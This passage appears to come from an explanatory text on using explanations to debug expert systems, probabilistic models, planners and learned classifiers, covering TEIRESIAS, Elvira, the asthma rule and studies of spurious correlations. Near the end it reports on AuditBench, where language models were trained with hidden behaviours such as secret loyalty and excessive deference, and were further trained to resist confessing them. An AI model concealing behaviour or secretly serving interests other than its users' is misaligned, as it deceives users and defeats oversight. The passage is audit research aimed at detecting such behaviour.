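Before changing the rule, someone has to find out whether the program or the specialist is wrong. If the laboratory's culture grows *Acinetobacter*, the specialist was right, and the developers can add a rule for patients who have just had surgery. They should then rerun the program on this patient to see whether the new rule works, and on earlier patients to see whether it makes any correct advice wrong.

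When a user disagrees with the program, the user is often wrong. Suppose the program is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, a specialist is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26% of cases. The specialist will be right in 18% and the program in 8%, so about 31% of the specialist's objections will be mistaken. For a doctor who is right 70% of the time, about 63% of objections will be mistaken. Developers who changed the model after every objection would often make it worse.

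Explanations help settle these disagreements because a single premise is usually easier to check than a diagnosis. A doctor might reject a diagnosis of *Neisseria* because they remember the stain as gram-positive. When the explanation shows that the laboratory reported it as gram-negative, the doctor can look up the report and withdraw the objection.

### Tracing a missing rule in MYCIN

TEIRESIAS, the program that helped experts correct MYCIN's rules, led them through most of these steps. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN has diagnosed a bacterial infection of the bloodstream and lists two likely causes, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* are missing.

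TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search and starts with *Pseudomonas*. It displays the rule that led to this conclusion. The rule applies when the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its category is unknown, and it concludes *Pseudomonas* with a certainty of only 0.3. The expert accepts the rule but says that it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, which is *Enterobacteriaceae*.

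The next step is to find out why MYCIN had not established the category. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have established it and marks the condition that failed in each. One rule is for very young infants with meningitis and requires the gram stain to be unknown. The other failed because of where the patient had caught the infection. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing.

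The expert types a new rule in English: if the infection is in the bloodstream and the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*. TEIRESIAS interprets English mainly by looking for keywords, and turns these two conditions into four. The expert corrects them with a simple editor. TEIRESIAS then points out that similar rules usually include how the organism entered the body. It suggests adding that the organism came through the gut, as MYCIN recorded for this patient, and the expert agrees.

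Finally, TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for the reason the rule is needed, stores the answer with the rule, and reruns the consultation. MYCIN now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule corrects all three errors because it establishes the category. The rule for *Pseudomonas* then no longer applies, and another rule uses the category to infer that the two missing organisms are likely.

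By the end of the search, the expert has a much easier question to answer. Davis contrasts asking experts what a program should know about patients with showing them an error and the reasoning behind it, then asking "what is it that you know and the system doesn't". He thinks the second approach helps experts state knowledge they have never put into words.

The session demonstrates the method but does not test whether experts can find real faults. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule and also played the expert, so he knew that a single new rule could repair it. He expects the method to work best late in a program's development, when only a few rules are missing. Earlier, whole areas of the subject may be missing, and entering rules one at a time is less suitable.

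TEIRESIAS also leaves the expert to decide whether the expert or the model is mistaken. It would have accepted the same rule from an expert who was wrong about *Pseudomonas*, and reported the problem fixed. Its suggestions are a partial check, since they come from comparing a new rule with patterns in the existing ones. But Davis warns that this assumes the existing rules are a good guide, and that TEIRESIAS may persist in the wrong direction when they are not.

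Rerunning the consultation shows only that the new rule works for one patient. The condition about the gut came from that patient's record, so it was certain to hold in the rerun, but the correct condition might be broader. Davis also calls the effect of a new rule on the other rules a difficult problem that he considered only briefly. Developers can reduce this risk by rerunning a full collection of solved cases after every change.

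TEIRESIAS could also look for gaps before anyone noticed a mistake, by listing the conclusions with the fewest and weakest rules. In one example, it reports that only two rules can identify an organism as enterococcus and prompts the user for another. This is a crude guide to what is missing, because three or four rules may cover one topic completely while a hundred are too few for another.

### Debugging a Bayesian network

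A Bayesian network's calculations seem to have little in common with human thinking, as Luque and Díez note in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*. This makes faults harder to spot in a network than in a set of rules. A doctor can often tell at once whether a MYCIN rule is sensible, but may have no idea whether a probability of 0.44 is right.

Experts also find it hard to supply the numbers for a model. Oniśko (2007) writes in *Knowledge Acquisition from Human Experts for Building Bayesian Network Models* that experts know their subject but rarely have experience in turning this knowledge into a model. A mistaken estimate may show up only as an odd result elsewhere in the network.

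In the network for the meningitis patient, 30% of comparable patients have *Neisseria*, and the laboratory reports a gram-negative coccus for 90% of those patients and 5% of the others. If someone enters the 5% as 50%, the report raises the probability of *Neisseria* from 0.30 to only 0.44, instead of 0.89. An explanation that shows this small effect may prompt a specialist to object that the report should raise the probability much more. When the specialist looks at the figures behind the link, the mistake is obvious, because they imply that the laboratory would report a gram-negative coccus for half of all patients without *Neisseria*.

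Without seeing those figures, the specialist might change the wrong number. Raising the share of patients with *Neisseria* from 30% to 81% would bring this patient's probability to 0.88, which looks right. But if the laboratory did not report a gram-negative coccus, the network would give a probability of 0.46 instead of the correct 0.04. Several changes can correct the advice for one patient, but most of them will make the advice worse for others.

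Elvira, a public software tool for building probabilistic models, displays the influences in a network as well as its results. It colours each link by whether the influence is positive or negative, and draws stronger influences with thicker lines. If someone had swapped the 90% and the 5%, the link between *Neisseria* and the laboratory report would appear in the colour for a negative influence, and the specialist could notice this before entering any patient's data.

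Elvira's developers used these explanations while building Prostanet, a network for diagnosing prostate cancer. A urologist had estimated its probabilities subjectively. *Knowledge Acquisition in PROSTANET* (Lacave and Díez, 2003) reports that the explanations helped the developers define the network's structure and obtain and refine the urologist's estimates. *Use of Elvira's explanation facility for debugging probabilistic expert systems* (Lacave, Onisko and Díez, 2006) discusses the same approach for Prostanet and Hepar II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders.

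Elvira can also show the probabilities for several sets of findings at once, so that developers can compare them. OpenMarkov, a similar tool, can do the same. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging* illustrates this with MEDIASTINET, a model for finding out whether lung cancer has spread to the middle of the chest. Red bars show the probabilities before any tests, and blue bars show them for a patient with a positive CT scan and a negative needle biopsy. These results conflict, so a specialist can use the comparison to judge whether the model gives each test a reasonable weight.

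All of these checks use the specialist's judgment as the standard. If the urologist who estimated the probabilities also decides which results look wrong, any misconception that affects both the estimates and the review will remain in the network. Records of actual patients or a second specialist could expose it. To measure how much explanations help, researchers could plant known faults in a network and compare how many faults specialists find with and without explanations.

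Users who did not build the model may also notice gaps in it. In the INSITE experiment, participants tended to criticise ALARM's model as too simple more often when they saw explanations.

### What students found missing

Khan and colleagues generated explanations for the recommendations of their course-advising MDP. The explanations told students how likely the recommended courses were to help them meet their degree requirements. To find out what students thought of the explanations, the researchers recruited 37 students from the computer science department at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student saw five recommendations with explanations, three generated by the program and two written by human advisers, so the students gave 111 judgements of the program's explanations.

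| Judgement of the program's explanation | Number out of 111 |
|---|---|
| The student could understand it without further information | 65 |
| The student thought it was accurate | 84 |
| It gave the student extra information that helped with the decision | 79 |
| The student wanted information beyond what it contained | 77 |
| The student initially disagreed with the recommendation | 26 |

In nine of the 26 disagreements, the explanation persuaded the student to accept the recommendation. In most of the other 17, the student's decision depended on something the model did not include. Students wanted the advice to take account of their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of a course.

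These students had found a gap in the model's rewards. The model rewarded only degree requirements, so its explanations gave only reasons related to them. A student who hoped to work in computer graphics might read that two database courses were likely to lead to graduation on time. That could be true and still not be a good reason for that student to take them. Rewording the explanation would not resolve the disagreement, because the model had no information about careers.

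The advisers raised the same objection when they saw the explanations, and doubted that an online system could replace human advisers. Khan and colleagues replied that other researchers had developed ways to ask students about their preferences and include the answers in such a model. Repairing this model would mean adding rewards that differ from student to student.

The model could also help users find mistakes in their own judgment. Its probabilities came from the records of about 14,000 undergraduates, and advisers thought these would help them check their impressions of which courses were easy or hard. An adviser who considers a course easy may be remembering a few strong students. When an adviser's estimate of a pass rate differs from the model's, the records are probably the better guide, but they don't show what a particular student wants to do after graduation.

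The study measured whether students agreed with the advice, not whether they made better decisions. The nine changes of mind might have led to choices that suited the students better or worse. Khan and colleagues did not follow what happened to students who took different courses. They also did not show the program's recommendations without explanations, so some students might have come to agree even without them.

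When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% of students chose the program's and the adviser's together, 32% chose only the adviser's and 11% chose only the program's. Preferring both is sensible if advisers know about careers and the program has information about pass rates.

### Repairing probabilities from an expert's corrections

An expert may know which action is right without knowing which number in the model is wrong. Khan (2013), in *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, points out that MDPs often have hundreds of thousands of states or more, and that designers adjust the parameters by trial and error until the advice looks acceptable. Even then, they cannot be sure that the model reflects what they intended.

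Khan, Poupart and Agosta, in *Iterative Model Refinement of Recommender MDPs Based on Expert Feedback*, automated part of this work in 2013. Their method takes a list of states in which an expert has named the right action, and searches for transition probabilities that make the model recommend it. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the best policy afterwards. If the expert says that the right action is *b*, the new probabilities should satisfy

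*Q*(*s*, *b*) ≥ *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *δ* for every other action *a*

The method maximizes the margin *δ*. If *δ* is zero or more, the model satisfies all the expert's corrections. If the corrections contradict one another, no model can satisfy them all, so the method searches for the one that violates them least.

For example, suppose recovery is worth 100. According to the model, drug A cures 70% of patients and drug B cures 75%, but B has side effects that cost 10. Drug A is then worth 70 and B is worth 65, so the system recommends A. A specialist says that B is better. Writing *p* for each drug's cure rate, the correction becomes

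100*p*(B) − 10 ≥ 100*p*(A)

so B's cure rate must be at least 10 percentage points higher than A's. Raising B's rate to 80% would achieve this, and so would lowering A's to 65%. The specialist's correction rules out the original pair of numbers but does not show which of them was wrong.

The calculation is harder when the advice covers several steps. If a test finds a fault with probability *p* and the repair that follows works with probability *q*, the expected reward depends on *p* × *q*. Changing both numbers at once makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Khan and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by changing one group of probabilities at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

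This is possible because, in diagnosing a machine, nobody needs to repeat a test whose result will not change, so the process never returns to an earlier state. The method groups the states by how many test results are already known. Any sequence of tests passes through each group once, so the expected reward contains no products of probabilities from the same group. With the probabilities in the other groups fixed, finding the best values for one group is a linear problem that standard software can solve. The method works through the groups in turn, repeats until the result stops improving, and if necessary starts again from random values.

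A model refined to agree with an expert can be less accurate than the original. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues refined a small diagnostic model that had four tests and four possible causes. When they treated every state's probabilities as separate numbers, the refined model satisfied the expert's corrections but was further from the true probabilities than the original model. A version that kept the structure of the problem, in which each result depends on only a few others, did better. The method also maximizes the margin and does not penalize moving far from the original probabilities, which may contribute to this error.

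They also used records from a manufacturing company. Over seven weeks, its staff had logged 157 diagnostic sessions, which produced a network with 115 tests and 82 root causes. Only 20 sessions involved more than two tests, and these yielded 32 corrections, inferred from the order in which the expert had chosen the tests. The corrections affected a part of the network with 54 tests and 30 causes. That part's largest section had more than 14 million states, so the method had to estimate expected rewards from a sample.

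Refinement brought the model closer to the true one and improved the advice. However, the 32 corrections were the only part of the test that came from the expert's choices in the factory. Nobody knew the true probabilities, so Khan and colleagues randomly generated 100 models that fitted the corrections and treated these as the truth. The results show that the method can recover information about a simulated process, but not that technicians would find faults sooner with the refined model.

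The method also assumes that the rewards are accurate and the expert is right. Suppose the specialist prefers drug B because its side effects are minor and should carry a penalty of only 2. With that penalty, B is worth 73 and A 70 at the original cure rates, so those rates need no correction. The method cannot change the penalty, so it would change the cure rates instead. The system would then recommend the specialist's drug but misstate patients' chance of recovery.

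In the course-advising study, a student might prefer a graphics course for career reasons that the model leaves out. The method could then satisfy the student only by making that course seem more likely to lead to a degree. An explanation could help the developers avoid this mistake by prompting the student to say what was missing.

Khan's thesis treats an expert's rejection of an explanation as a sign that the model is deficient. This is a reasonable suspicion, but experts are sometimes wrong, and they may choose a test for reasons unrelated to its diagnostic value, such as which equipment is available. Treating every correction as a strict requirement builds the expert's mistakes into the model. Khan also describes an extension for Bayesian networks that allows for inaccurate feedback.

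### Changing the user's model instead

Model reconciliation addresses disagreement by changing the user's model instead of the program's. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The best plan under the program's model may look foolish to a user with a different model of the situation. The program therefore looks for the smallest set of changes to the user's model that would make the plan best there too, and presents these changes as the explanation.

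Suppose a program advises a fire commander to send an engine from the south station, although the commander thinks the north station is quicker. The program's model differs from the commander's in three ways:

| | North station | South station |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's estimate | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The bridge on the northern route is closed | +12 | – |
| The northern crew is returning from another call | +5 | – |
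| The southern engine has to refuel | – | +8 |
| Program's estimate | 27 minutes | 23 minutes |

The smallest sufficient explanation is that the bridge is closed. This raises the commander's estimate for the north station to 22 minutes, so the south station is quicker. Mentioning only the crew would leave the two stations tied at 15 minutes. This explanation resembles the minimal sufficient explanation for an MDP, except that what it must include depends on what the user already thinks.

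If the commander later learns that the southern engine has to refuel, its time rises to 23 minutes and the north station again looks one minute faster. The program can prevent this by mentioning both the bridge and the crew at the start. The commander then expects the north station to take 27 minutes, so learning about the refuelling no longer changes the decision. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the shortest explanation from the shortest one that stays sufficient whatever else the user learns about the program's model.

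All of this assumes that the program's model is correct. Suppose the bridge reopened an hour ago. The north station then takes 15 minutes and the south station still takes 23, so the advice would delay the engine by eight minutes. A commander who has just driven over the bridge can reject the explanation and correct the program, but one without recent news of the bridge may accept the explanation and replace a correct belief with a false one.

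A short explanation can also leave out the premise that is wrong. Suppose the bridge is closed, but refuelling will take 20 minutes instead of the eight the program estimated. The engine from the south station will now take 35 minutes and the one from the north station 27. The program's explanation still mentions only the bridge, so the commander can confirm that it is true and still send the wrong engine. Someone at the south station might have spotted the mistake if the program had shown its refuelling estimate.

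To help find faults as well as persuade, a program would have to present each difference as something that either it or the commander might have wrong. It could ask the commander to confirm that the bridge is closed before giving the closure as a reason. It would also have to show the differences that count against its plan, at least those where a small error would change the advice. This makes the explanation longer, and checking it takes time that a fire commander may not have.

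RADAR-X, a later planning system by Karthik Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, lets users propose an alternative to its plan and explains why it chose its own plan instead. It also treats the alternative as evidence of the user's preferences, and can suggest a revised plan that takes them into account. For instance, the commander might want to keep the southern engine near a hospital, which is the kind of reason the course-advising model could not represent.

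The program can revise a plan to fit a commander's preference without being given the reason for it. But if the commander insists on the north station because the bridge has reopened, and the program treats this as a preference, its model will still wrongly show the bridge as closed. The program would send the northern engine this time and recommend the slower route again at the next fire.

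## Finding faults in models learned from data

A model learned from records has no premises written by one specialist that another could dispute, and many of its faults come from the data. A typical fault is a **spurious correlation**, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for 90% of patients who have a certain lung disease, because they are too ill to move, and for 10% of those who don't. A model that has learned only to recognise the scanner will be right about 90% of the hospital's patients, both in the training data and among new patients, so an ordinary test there won't reveal the fault. At a hospital that uses the portable scanner for half of each group, the model will be right about only 50% of patients.

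*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Researchers call this kind of reliance on an irrelevant cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

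Developers may be able to find a fault in a model learned from data by reading the model. If the model is too complicated to read, they have to infer the fault from an explanation computed afterwards, and that explanation may be wrong.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that studied whether learned models could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

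Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by the scientific society AAAS, describes how the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

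The rule was therefore accurate for patients who received the usual care, and testing it on more of them would only have confirmed it. Using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because it could have led hospitals to send home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without patients who had asthma. But they could not read the networks to find out what else was wrong. For instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method that was less accurate but easier to read.

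Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a newer type of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from some pairs of features:

score = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fᵢ* is a graph of how much a feature such as age raises or lowers the risk, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heatmap for a pair of features. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The new model scored 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read, and 0.843 for logistic regression. For these data, at least, developers did not have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

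The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. A developer can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk too. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed investigating before changing the model.

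The graphs are the model itself, so it certainly uses asthma in this way. But redrawing the graph requires medical judgment, because the data cannot show how many patients with asthma would have died without intensive care. The fault stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. A pattern that exaggerated a real risk would be much easier to overlook.

### Wolves, horses and watermarks

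Developers usually examine image classifiers through feature attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they also tested whether these attributions can expose a spurious correlation. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light.

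Ribeiro and colleagues used a model that classified animals in photographs as wolves or huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The model had misclassified two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that showed which parts of each image had most influenced the prediction.

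| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without an explanation. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have made students distrust that as well.

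*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 people, including one on the husky task, that tested whether explanations help only by making people pay more attention. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting what the classifier would do, which suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none. Baer and colleagues' experiment with partly wrong heatmaps left that question open.

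In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault that nobody had planted in a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was good at recognising horses, but its heatmaps for some horse photographs focused on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source.

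To check whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited the photographs. Removing the tag from horse photographs made the classifier much less likely to predict "horse". When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

The neural network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through the heatmaps by hand but found with a program that groups similar heatmaps. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make photographs square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes because of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions.

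The edited photographs are much better evidence than the heatmaps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in the third, none did.

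The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. However, heatmaps highlighted the watermark in test photographs for all the networks, even those trained without it. The presence of a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly a heatmap highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been linked to dogs in the training data explained at most 3%.

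Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly responded to conspicuous features such as sharp edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion about the horse tag still holds because they also edited the photographs. But a developer who looked only at heatmaps could have reached the same conclusion about a classifier that ignored the tag.

### Planted faults

Researchers can plant a fault in a model to test whether explanations reveal it. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a neural network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network predicted the matching animal 97% of the time. Heatmaps explaining its predictions correctly highlighted the background.

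Heatmaps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers trained a network with the wrong labels on 10% of its images, its heatmaps for those images looked much like the heatmaps from a network trained with the right labels. Some methods produced almost the same heatmaps even after the researchers reset the network's upper layers, which erased what those layers had learned.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw predictions and heatmaps for different breeds of dog, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of heatmap, and 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. It was 1 or 2 for the model trained with wrong labels, mainly because people could see that it named the wrong breeds.

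Most people who saw the model that relied on backgrounds said the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the predictions when they know too little about the subject to recognise a wrong answer.

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people can find a fault they do not already suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate bone age. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays and checked that the prediction usually changed to "pre-puberty".

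Heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes when these were present, but were unreliable for the blur. They also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the model did not rely on it. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For dog breeds, the four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it did not. The difference was clearer for the hand X-rays, where they scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not.

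In the same study, 200 people used the five-point scale to rate models that classify dog breeds. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious correlations. Besides heatmaps, they tested concept scores (which measure how much a model relies on something the user specifies, such as stripes) and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

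| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. A concept score can confirm a suspicion about stripes, but only if someone thinks to test for them. Without a warning, people who saw explanations were somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model than people who saw none. Their median rating was still 3, which is neutral, and those who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model as about the faulty one.

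*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing how well types of explanation do this. A good score would show that an explanation contains a clue to the fault, but experimenters would still have to test whether people notice it.

### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a readable model like the one for pneumonia, and five used SHAP to explain a less readable one. The researchers had prepared six problems, most by altering the data, and asked the participants a question about each.

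| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data were too old for predicting current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| A few wrong predictions were too little to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Replacing some high earners' ages with the average, 38, had created a false peak | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
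| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of about 2.5 of the six problems, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion. The first two problems could be recognised from general experience. The other four came from altered data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 attempts. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the false peak at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

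Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw normal explanations, and others saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. The rearranged explanations made people less confident that the model was reasonable. But the people who saw them were no less likely to consider the model ready for use, and no more likely to mention suspicions about it. Across the groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready.

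People read the readable model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's, but fewer than 6% of participants could correctly say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. Participants with more machine learning experience read the graphs better and were more reluctant to use the model. Neither study had a group without explanations, so they do not show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies, of both professionals and lay people, that found similar misuse and excessive trust.

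### Correcting a model through its explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a way for users to correct the faults they find, using a classifier that distinguished online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on messages from the same source as its training data, partly because it had learned clues such as the writers' names. It was only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these clues scored lower on the messages (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

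People without expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better of two versions of a classifier when they saw explanations of both. In a separate test, participants looked at the words that had influenced the worse version and marked those it should ignore. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers were much better at classifying websites the participants had never seen.

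In **explanatory debugging**, the user corrects a model by editing its explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program that sorts messages into folders about hockey and baseball (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). The program shows each word it uses as a bar, whose height indicates how strongly the word suggests either sport. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

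The program estimates the probability of a word in each folder as

*P*(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

Here *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's messages, *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1, and the sums run over all the words. Suppose there are 100 different words and each folder contains 900 words in total. "Goalie" occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, so its probabilities are 2/1,000 and 1/1,000. A user who knows that only hockey has goalies can drag up the hockey bar for "goalie". If this raises the word's *p* for hockey to 9, its probability there becomes 10/1,008, which is about ten times its probability for baseball instead of twice.

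Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve the program, which started with only ten labelled messages. Everyone could label more messages, but only one of the two groups could also see and edit the explanations. Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging in that folder that the program finds. A perfect score is 1.

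| | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all the words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Editing explanations was more efficient when labels were scarce. But people who only labelled messages produced about four times as many labels, and these produced a better classifier when it could use every word. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from seeing the explanations and how much from being able to edit the words.

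Kulesza and colleagues report that explanatory debugging increased understanding by 52%. But during the test of understanding, only the group with explanations received a display of the important words for the test messages. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious connection to the topic, where this display would have helped most. Both groups did badly on questions about how the number of messages in each folder affected the predictions.

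The program used a simple model whose word weights it could display exactly. A heatmap only approximates how a neural network reaches its output, so someone who uses one to correct the network may correct a fault it does not have. Another approach is to train a model on people's reasons from the start. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that, on three datasets with spurious features, classifiers trained this way did better than those trained without explanations.

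### Testing suspicions by changing the input

When people cannot read a model directly, developers can use explanations most reliably to identify possible faults, which they then test by changing the input. They can also look for faults by changing the input without first consulting an explanation, which matters for language models because their stated reasons may leave out what influenced their answers.

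In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly did not reveal the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated them with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation, so that the agent could examine the responses.

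Sheshadri and colleagues' AI agent found planted behaviours more easily in models trained on artificial documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made the behaviours harder to find. The researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, whereas a spurious correlation is usually an accident that nobody has trained the model to conceal. Because the study tested an AI agent, its results also do not show how well people would do with the same tools.

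Developers could apply the same method to a language model that advises on meningitis. Another model could write hundreds of versions of a patient's record that differ only in details that should not matter, such as the name of the hospital or the order of the test results. If the advice changes with the hospital's name, the developers have found a fault, even if the explanations never mention the hospital.
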